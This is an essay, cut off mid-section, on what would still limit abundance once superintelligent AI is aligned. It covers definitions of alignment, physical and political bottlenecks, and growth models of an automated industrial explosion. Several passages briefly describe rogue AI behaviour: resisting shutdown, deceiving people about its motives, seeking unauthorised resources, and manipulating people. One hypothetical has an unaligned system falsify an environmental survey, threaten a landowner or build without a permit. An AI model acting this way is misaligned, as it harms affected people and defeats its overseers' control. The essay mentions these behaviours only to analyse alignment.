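# What would still limit abundance after a superintelligent AI had been aligned

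## What alignment would settle and what it would leave open

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence reliably act as the people it serves intend, within the law and under human oversight. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the writing on alignment asks how to solve the problem and what would happen if nobody did. A separate question is whether solving it would quickly lead to material abundance and, if not, what would hold abundance back. Abundance here means a large and widely shared rise in the goods, services and health that people can obtain. A rise in total output alone does not qualify, since a small group could keep all of it.

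### The assumption that everything else follows

The best-known short statement of the optimistic view comes from Demis Hassabis's 2010 pitch to potential investors in DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded. He told them that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said that he had originally meant science and medicine, and that the second step is now much broader and includes productivity. Fortune (2026) quoted the same mission in an article on his prediction of "radical abundance".

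Among people who worry about AI safety, the assumption takes a more careful form, the "all or nothing" view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) rejects this view, which holds that humanity will either fail to align superintelligence and permanently lose power, or succeed and use the aligned system to solve its remaining problems. Its proponents conclude that, either way, alignment is the only problem worth working on now.

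MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that technology would speed up while human learning, conversation and political timetables kept roughly their old pace. As of March 2025, they estimated that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. They estimated that the cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster, because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold. They argue that if this continued after AI matched human researchers, a century of technical progress could fit into a decade. They compare the result to living through the inventions of 1925 to 2025 while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day.

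They also object that great wealth could stay in a few hands, or that regulation could prevent it in countries where entrenched interests oppose AI-driven growth. They add that some decisions, such as agreements to share power, have to be made before superintelligence arrives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that superintelligent advisers might improve decisions significantly and that many problems are best left until such advisers exist. The argument from uneven speed is also an argument for delay and mistakes, so someone who holds the optimistic view could accept all of it and still expect abundance a decade or two later. The point about ownership is harder to answer this way, because waiting does not by itself spread wealth. In his later essay *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives rough estimates close to his own: humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and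 if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. The 10% figure refers to the value of the whole future, of which goods and services are only a part.

### What counts as alignment, and whom it serves

Whether alignment is enough depends heavily on what the word means. In the first essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his definition on two conditions. The first, Safety, is avoiding a loss of control. He considers an AI to have gone rogue when it resists shutdown, deceives people about its motives, seeks unauthorised resources or pursues power in some similar way, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The second condition, Benefits, is access to the main benefits of superintelligence. A full solution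 also requires that people build superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities.

Carlsmith's condition requires only access, so he counts it as met even if people could have used superintelligent AI to cure cancer and chose not to, or if a totalitarian regime puts the technology mainly to bad uses. Both conditions can therefore hold in a world without abundance. Carlsmith mentions some of the reasons: the need for real-world experiments, new infrastructure, and permission, since rules that stop humans from building houses would stop AIs as well. He describes a solution to alignment, in his sense, as very far from enough on its own.

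Carlsmith uses "complete alignment" for a much stronger standard, under which an AI would fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. If such a system had free rein, the future would go well almost by definition, at least in the eyes of the people whose values it has. Some of the confidence behind the "all or nothing" view seems to come from this standard. Carlsmith sets it aside because he does not think the main benefits require it. Even complete alignment would not remove physical delays, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow.

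The phrase "the people it serves" leaves open who those people are. An AI that serves its developer may put the company's revenue first, and one that serves a state may put weapons ahead of housing. If each copy serves its own user, the same model will work with equal skill for a builder and for the neighbour who wants to block the building. Humanity as a whole gives no instructions, so for an AI to serve everyone, someone would have to choose a procedure for combining what billions of people want.

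Carlsmith's definition does not distinguish between these options. If a dictator hands an army to an AI general and the general invades another country as the dictator wished, the AI has not gone rogue. Adding "within the law" to the definition of alignment rules out some cases like this, but fewer where the dictator also writes the law. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends strong rules that require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, along with security measures that restrict the access of even senior executives. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open who would have access in the first place, which could be the heads of a few AI companies, influential groups inside one country, or nearly everyone. In *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, Barnes argues that AI could let a single person's wishes prevail, whereas society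 is now steered by the combined preferences of many people, which are more moderate and more reliably benevolent than those of one person picked at random.

### How much more intelligence would help

Even if the system serves the right people and they want abundance, alignment doesn't settle how much greater intelligence would help. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much additional intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period.

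The system he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in days, and equally the idea that it would add very little. In between, he expects other factors to become scarce as intelligence becomes plentiful, and he guesses at five:

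- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and experiments often have to run one after another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days of forecast.
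- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power works technically, but in Amodei's view regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced its impact.
- Physical laws. Erasing one bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

Amodei expects several of these limits to weaken with time. Researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a larger accelerator to supply missing data, or reform the clinical trial system. AI would be heavily constrained at first but would gradually work around every limit except physical law. His forecasts for medicine depend on this expectation. He also thinks AI will probably improve AI, but that the same outside limits will constrain the effect on the rest of science.

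Amodei's list of obstacles is more credible than his claim that they will fade, because the head of an AI company has little commercial reason to invent obstacles to his own product. He describes plausible ways they could fade but gives no general measure of how long that would take. Carlsmith adds that where the non-cognitive bottlenecks are large enough, full superintelligence might bring little more than a fast AI slightly better than a human expert, because both would spend their time waiting for the same experiment.

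### The limits that an aligned AI would respect

In his account of human constraints, Amodei writes that many things are impossible without breaking laws, harming people or disrupting society, and that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things". An unaligned system asked to double a country's electricity supply might falsify an environmental survey, threaten a landowner or start building without a permit, whereas an aligned one would apply for the permit and wait for the answer. In this respect alignment slows abundance by ruling out shortcuts that a very capable agent could otherwise take, a consequence Amodei does not develop.

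While it waited, the aligned system could design a plant that does less harm to its neighbours, prepare a better application, or show legislators what a rule costs and draft a replacement. It could not trick them into passing the replacement, since Carlsmith includes manipulation of users and designers among the marks of rogue behaviour. He admits that manipulation is sometimes hard to distinguish from very powerful persuasion, and a superintelligent adviser would regularly face borderline cases.

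An aligned AI's respect for the law would also have mixed effects on people's welfare. Safety rules protect people, and most people would want a powerful AI to obey them. But Amodei considers many human structures inefficient or actively harmful, and an aligned AI would have to work within the harmful ones too until people changed them. Alignment would not determine how fast they did so, because that depends on politics.

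### Four kinds of limit

Amodei lists what intelligence needs besides itself. Sorting limits by what would have to change is more useful for judging how far aligned AI could loosen them. His list also has no separate entry for the existing stock of factories and mines, or for conflicts over who gets what.

| Kind of limit | What sets it | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Natural law, or the time a process takes | A cell culture growing | Nothing, or a different process that avoids the step |
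| Capacity | The plant, grid or mines that exist now | Too few factories for a new drug | Investment and construction time |
| Chosen | Law, custom or consent | A required public notice period | A decision by the people concerned |
| Rivalry | One party's gain is another's loss | Social rank | A bargain, or a change in what people want |

A single delay often involves several kinds of limit. With a new vaccine, the immune system needs time to respond, which is a physical limit, and production capacity limits the number of doses. Approval is a chosen limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Buyers and sellers are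 also rivals over the price, because any saving for the buyer is a loss for the seller.

More production can end a rivalry only if the rivalry comes from shortage. Countries compete for the first doses of a vaccine, but they stop once factories have made enough for everyone. However large an economy grows, though, only one person can be the richest. Barnes lists relative wealth and relative social position among the desires that no amount of production can satisfy for everyone at once.

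### Growth rates and doubling times

People who disagree about how fast abundance would come usually disagree about growth rates, which are easier to compare as doubling times. If output grows at a continuous yearly rate r, it doubles after t years, where e^(rt) = 2, so t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. An ordinary annual growth rate g is equivalent to a continuous rate of r = ln(1 + g).

The International Monetary Fund forecasts world economic growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, the world economy would be 36% larger after a decade and would double in about 23 years. An economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 41% a year and be 32 times its original size after a decade.

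A forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in ten years implies much slower growth than a forecast that incomes will double every two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of progress to more than double average incomes. An exact doubling over ten years would mean income growth of about 7% a year, which is fast but far slower than a two-year doubling. For much faster growth, they rely on an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and the supply of robot labour multiplies.

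### Four views of what would follow

There are four broad views of what would happen once aligned superintelligence existed, and a person can hold more than one of them. The first is that a fully automated economy would reinvest its output in more machines and could double in size every year or two. The second is that a few essential tasks would be hard to automate and would keep total growth low, however productive everything else became. The third is that firms, laws and habits would take decades to adjust, as they did with electricity. The fourth is that abundance would depend on who owns and controls the AI, because output could soar while most people gained little.

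## The view that a fully automated economy could double every year or two

Building a second factory today is of little use if nobody is free to work in it. This is a large part of why rich economies consume most of what they produce and grow by only a few percent a year. The fast-growth view starts from the possibility that machines could do all the work, including making more machines. A country could then put much of its output into robots, chips and factories without running out of workers.

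### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise each of them in real time, improve how a factory runs and coordinate large projects.

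Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect by multiplying three gains. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so bringing everyone up to that level would roughly double output. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. People who lost office jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. Together these gains give a twelvefold rise, which they round down to tenfold. In a shorter summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this rise within a few years.

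The tenfold figure is probably the weakest number in the argument. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Twelve times as much effective labour would also need far more machines, materials and energy to produce twelve times the output. Damon Binder, whose calculation is described below, is more cautious about the gap between firms. He notes that a 90th-percentile plant in a typical manufacturing industry gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants. Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

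In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and can, as a group, build more of themselves. No single robot would have to copy itself. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think that with present-day hardware and plentiful AI to run it, the doubling time would be about a year. They reach this figure in two ways:

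- US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce itself in two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four.
- A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. At a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive to build in a hurry, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about a year.

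Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, from past data on how costs fall with experience, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, those would take three years in total, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some other limit would have to slow growth before then.

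The essay bases its limit on the third stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally faster to build than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the essay puts the shortest possible doubling time for robots at days or weeks. These animals show that physics allows complex things to replicate quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers could build tiny machines able to reproduce a whole industrial economy. The one-year estimate does not depend on such machines.

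### Binder's calculation

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that robots and AI can do every job and that technology otherwise stays the same. He then asks how quickly the existing kinds of factories and machines could produce more of themselves.

Binder's data come from input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, the latest available, and divides them into 398 sectors. He combines them with data on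 how much equipment each sector has and how fast it wears out.

The calculation starts from the material balance, the rule that everything an economy produces has to go somewhere. If x is a list of what each sector produces in a year, then, leaving foreign trade aside:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here Ax stands for goods that sectors use up in making other goods, such as steel in cars. Dx is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, B(dx/dt) is additional equipment, and c is household consumption. The matrix A lists the inputs used to make each product, and B lists the equipment each sector must already have for every dollar of yearly output.

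To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and looks for a mix of sectors that can all grow at the same rate, g. In that case dx/dt equals gx, and the balance becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Rearranging gives (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x. A list x that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left, meaning that the matrix changes its size but not its proportions. The factor 1/g is the eigenvalue. For tables of this kind, a theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that there is only one mix with positive output in every sector. The g that goes with it is the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

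An economy with only two sectors shows how this works. Suppose that:

- A machine maker uses $0.40 of steel for every $1 of machines it makes, and a steel mill uses $0.20 of its own steel for every $1 of steel.
- The machine maker needs $1 of installed machines for each $1 of yearly output, and the steel mill needs $2.
- A tenth of all installed machines wear out each year.

The right mix is $100 of machines and $50 of steel a year. The machine maker uses $40 of the steel and the mill uses the other $10. Each sector needs $100 of installed machines, for a total of $200. Each year, $20 of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the other $80 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 80/200, or 0.40 a year, and doubles in about 1.7 years.

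If both plants ran for twice as many hours, they would need only $100 of installed machines for the same output. If machines wear out with age and not with use, as Binder assumes in his main figures, only $10 of new machines would be replacements and the growth rate would rise to 0.90. This is why the hours that factories run affect his results so much.

### Costs and results

Labour still costs money in an automated economy, because robots and computers have to be built. Binder adds both to the tables as extra sectors. He assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, which is below current prices for most full-size models. If its work were valued at $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

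For computing, he uses Carlsmith's earlier estimate that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that, and costs around $425,000 including its share of the data centre. The server can run all year, while people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one server could replace more than a hundred workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the real number could be far lower or higher.

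The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost in turn. "Near-continuous" means plants have staff day and night but still stop for maintenance and cooling.

| Costs included | Current plant hours | Near-continuous | Every hour of the week | Doubling time, near-continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
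| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Plus household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

These are continuous rates, so 0.59 means output would be about 80% larger after a year. The cost of robots and computing makes little difference because they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. If they cost ten times as much, the near-continuous rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and output would still double in a year and a half. Construction lags matter more, since capital tied up in an unfinished building produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

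Binder's result agrees well with the one-year estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, but the two are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods. The tables also describe averages, so a shortage of one specialised product could go unnoticed if they group it with many ordinary ones.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to about 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Households could use few of the products directly.

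### Getting there from today's economy

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. If the two-sector economy started with $250 of installed machines that could make $100 of steel but only $50 of new machines a year, half of the new machines would replace worn-out ones. The stock would grow by just 10% in the first year, despite a surplus of steel. The United States has a similar problem, because it produces many consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools.

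Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes a 71-sector model of this transition. It calculates how to steer investment towards the fastest-growing mix, and its basic version keeps consumption at today's level. Binder treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy. In the model, energy production would double in about four years and again in another two. It would grow slowly at first because energy is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment, whereas machinery could double within months.

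The figures depend on how much people save and how long construction takes. If half of output is invested and the average construction lag is half a year, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If later doublings also took 2.3 years, it would be about 11 times its starting level after a decade. With 30% saved and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. These times start when full automation becomes possible and do not allow for investors hesitating.

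Total output could multiply even if most firms and households carried on as before at the beginning, which helps the fast-growth view considerably. In a simpler version of the model, a group of investors puts a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. With 13% of national income, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles after about five years. With only 0.1%, it still doubles after about twelve. The starting amount makes so little difference because the new sector grows exponentially.

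In the short run, though, Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and idle factories would start up again. Factory employment might rise while the boom lasted. An aligned AI could plan the expansion better than investors do now, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to be made.

### Faster production methods

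Today's factories were designed for a world where workers are expensive and have to be physically present. Later in his analysis, Binder asks how fast an automated economy could grow if it chose its methods afresh from those that exist or have existed. His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means the economy would double about every four to eight months.

Several changes contribute to this. An automated firm would not need offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department. It could bring weaker plants closer to the standard of the best ones. Cheaper equipment that wore out sooner would also make sense, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the money could double within a year. Firms could also use more labour and less machinery, since robot labour would cost about 8% of a human wage.

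Old methods are useful for this last purpose. The growth rate Binder calculates from the US tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers kept replacing workers with machinery. An economy with cheap robots could do better with a 1947 steel mill that has fifty workers and little equipment than with a modern mill that has five workers and a lot of equipment. Binder is most confident about removing offices and similar overheads, which by itself raises the rate to only 0.88. The higher figures depend on less certain estimates, such as how flimsy a machine can be before it stops being worth building. They also leave out household consumption, so they aren't directly comparable with the doubling time of 2.2 years in the last row of the table.

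### The assumption of full automation

The argument so far depends on machines being able to do all the work that production requires, as Binder acknowledges. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. That prediction "may be right", but he considers it a claim about technology rather than economics.

A superintelligence could, by definition, do nearly all cognitive work, but physical work such as laying pipes and repairing machines would remain. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. He thinks the hardware is less of a problem. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and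 more precise than human ones, but they lacked the ability to see and think. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

This is a good argument that robots would follow from superintelligence, though not that they would follow immediately. It also doesn't cover work that customers or the law require a human to do. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

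Vasco Grilo makes a different objection in a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but say "very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the input-output model, which gives only the fastest growth that production methods allow. Binder's case that people would choose fast growth rests on separate arguments about demand, saving and competition, which have much less data behind them.

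### Earlier growth models and Hammond's objections

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson calculated that machine intelligence could raise growth from 4.3% a year to around 40% (cited in Erdil and Besiroglu, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, 2023). In 2021, Davidson gave a 30% probability that growth would exceed 30% a year at some point this century, provided that people developed sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar threshold and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Their estimate includes the chance that the automation happens, so it would be higher in a world that already had the necessary AI.

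Erdil and Besiroglu made three arguments for rapid growth. The first is that more output pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further, so growth keeps accelerating. The second is that automating many tasks within a short period would cause a surge in output, though possibly a temporary one. The third is that, even without new ideas, the economy can grow by investing output in machines and AI workers, at a rate proportional to the share invested. They estimated that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, and that at this price growth would exceed 30% a year if people invested at least 20% of output.

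Binder's model gives much slower growth for the same rate of saving. A fifth of 0.59 is about 0.12, which means doubling in just under six years. The main reason is that Erdil and Besiroglu let cheap AI workers make up for scarce machines, while Binder keeps the proportions fixed in his basic model. A construction site with one crane and a thousand robots would produce much more in their model than in his. How well plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones is one of the most important disagreements in the subject.

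The economist Samuel Hammond criticised both Davidson's work and Erdil and Besiroglu's in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

One of Hammond's objections is that the models depend on a knife-edge assumption. If AI makes labour as easy to produce as machines, output can be written as Y = AK^α, where K is the stock of capital, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. When α is exactly 1, doubling the capital doubles the output, and growth can continue at the same rate forever. If α is slightly below 1, growth gradually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond doubts that anyone can know α precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

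An α below 1 matters a great deal for the distant future but much less for the first decade. Leaving wear aside, the growth rate of capital is proportional to K^(α−1). If α were 0.9, a tenfold increase in capital would lower a growth rate of 0.59 to about 0.47. If α were 0.7, the same increase would halve the rate to about 0.30, and capital would still double every 2.3 years. The economy could therefore become many times larger before diminishing returns brought growth back to normal. α would fall below 1 mainly because production depends on inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land.

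Hammond also points out that research is getting harder. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that US research productivity halves every 13 years. He adds that growing returns in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy, because people get tired of pizza and start buying hamburgers, and an idea for making better pizza may not help with hamburgers. These are serious problems for Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument, but they do not affect Binder's main calculation, which assumes no new ideas and no growing returns.

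The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed a range of growth models in a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and their conclusion supports Binder on this point. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research, whereas automating research alone may not.

Hammond's point about institutions is harder to answer. Erdil and Besiroglu had noted that China sustained growth of around 10% a year. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base, and that a passenger in a car can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. He thinks growth at the predicted speed would involve massive violations of property rights, because existing institutions couldn't handle so much economic activity. If he is right, an aligned AI would have to wait for new laws before growing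 the economy that fast.

### Who would buy the output

Hammond's other main objection is that demand is limited, because people are the final customers for everything and have only so many hours a day to enjoy things. His example is Jay Leno, the American comedian, who owns a huge collection of cars but can drive only one at a time. Hammond argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the industrial equivalent of empty cities.

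The simplest reply is that people are nowhere near having enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, so there would be useful things to make for at least the first several years. But the estimate covers what people could use, not what they could pay for. If most of the income went to a few owners, many people could still need houses and clinics that nobody with money wanted to build.

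In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed a more extreme fear, that automation would destroy so many incomes that the economy would shrink. Imas said this would happen only if rich people reached a fixed limit on what they wanted to buy and also stopped investing the rest of their money. Neither seems likely while machines offer high returns. This argument suggests that the economy wouldn't shrink, but it doesn't show that demand would double every year.

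In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people did not want much more food when it became cheaper, so agriculture shrank from a dominant source of jobs in 1900 to less than 1% of US output. They still think that physical production as a whole could grow enormously. Trammell makes a similar point in the interview with Patel. He imagines a Mongolian economist of the distant past, who might have predicted that rich people would soon have enough yurts, yoghurt and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but they found many new things to buy.

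Trammell also explains why output could multiply without making people proportionally richer. If each robot could build a hundred more within a year, the return measured in robots would be 10,000%, but the owner would gain very little if the price of a robot fell by 99% over the same year. Binder avoids this difficulty by measuring physical output without converting it into GDP. His growth rates are therefore not forecasts of income, and they cannot be compared directly with the 30% threshold, which refers to world output as statistical agencies measure it.

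### Whether owners would reinvest enough

An economy grows at the Von Neumann rate only if it reinvests everything, and people have to eat. Binder estimates how much they would save with a standard rule that economists derive from the work of Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the return on investment, in this case the Von Neumann rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is small, the share of output people save is roughly 1/η. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so people would save between half and nearly all of output. With r at 0.59, growth would be between about 0.30 and 0.59. Binder's illustrative figure of 0.32 is near the bottom of this range.

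The rule describes a single planner choosing sensibly for the whole economy, and Binder admits that he has no good reason to trust any particular model of saving under such conditions. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which he attributes partly to a lack of workers for new factories. Automation would remove that constraint. In the August 2026 article, he calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Halving the rate of 0.59, which includes lags and resource costs, gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

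Some owners would probably save more than others, and their share of the wealth would grow. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg could sell his Meta shares and spend the money, but prefers to let the company build data centres. Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas is less sure. He points out that past industrialists tended to spend their fortunes eventually, often on libraries and other ways to win admiration. Trammell replies that heirs and foundations broke up many of those fortunes, which might happen less often if people lived much longer.

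At the growth rates in Binder's model, this process would take years rather than generations. If a few owners with a tenth of all capital reinvested everything and their capital grew at a rate of 0.8 a year, while everyone else reinvested half and grew at 0.4, the small group would own as much as everyone else combined in about five and a half years. But the argument is partly circular, since high savers overtake the others this quickly only if investment already earns very high returns.

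### Competition between states and firms

Competition gives owners another reason to reinvest. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Industrial output can be turned into weapons, so the second country might not feel safe consuming so much. Firms face similar but milder pressure, because a company that pays out its profits falls behind one that builds more factories.

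Binder uses the same reasoning against the idea that governments would forbid fast growth. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could also stop every other country. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only with lasting global coordination.

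This is a strong reason to expect that someone would try, but a weaker reason to expect a doubling every year across the world. A government that wants growth still has to deal with landowners, voters and courts, and the countries most willing to override them may not have the best technology or supply chains. States that fear an arms race also have a reason to negotiate limits, and aligned AI might help them do so.

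Competition also gives more reason to expect fast growth than to expect abundance. A country that reinvests everything to keep up with its rivals leaves nothing extra for its people, and one that spends the proceeds on drones may never build houses. Binder accepts this. He believes everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, but he expects the biggest constraints to be "political rather than physical".

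## The view that a few unautomated tasks would hold growth back

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy in which machines do every job. Many economists expect people to keep doing some jobs for a long time, and they argue that those jobs would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow. For example, a shortage of nurses would limit how many patients a hospital could treat, even if it had unlimited computing power.

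Past inventions give this view some support. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Jones argues that this is because computers took over only some tasks. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

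Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. The economist Michael Kremer used the same idea in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for a bad seal.

The historical record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no earlier invention could choose which matrix to invert as well as invert it. Jones also raised another possible explanation for the steady 2% growth in a talk of the same name in May 2026. Growth might have slowed without a regular supply of great inventions, and AI may be the latest one to keep it going.

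### Why the scarcest task limits output

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn the idea of weak links into a model of the US economy. They treat output, Y, as a combination of many tasks. If Y_i is the amount of task i, the simplest version is:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and at their preferred value of 0.3 it is about −2.3. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a task that machines perform in unlimited quantities drops out of the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, Y would equal the amount of the remaining task.

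Suppose that machines do the tasks that earn half of all income, people do the rest, and σ is 0.3. Doubling what the machines produce would raise total output by about 25%. A tenfold increase would raise it by 34%, and an infinite increase by 35%. Once the machines produce ten times as much, further increases add almost nothing unless people produce more too.

Prices would change even more than output. In this example, the tenfold increase would cut the machines' share of income from 50% to about half a percent, because their products would become much cheaper. People would spend nearly all their money on the human tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A string quartet, the usual example, takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere. Activities like this take a growing share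 of spending, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards their growth rate.

### How automation has raised productivity so far

In the model, a firm can perform each task with people or with machines:

Y_i = ψ_k K_i + ψ_ℓ L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and workers that the firm assigns to the task, and each ψ is the amount that one unit of either produces. A firm switches to machines when they can do the task as cheaply as workers can, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. If machines get 4% better each year and workers get 0.5% better, 20 years after the switch the machines do about twice as much work per dollar as the workers they replaced would have done.

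Jones and Tonetti derive an equation for the growth of productivity, meaning the growth in output that additional workers and machines do not explain:

productivity growth = baseline + s_K × (machine improvement − human improvement)

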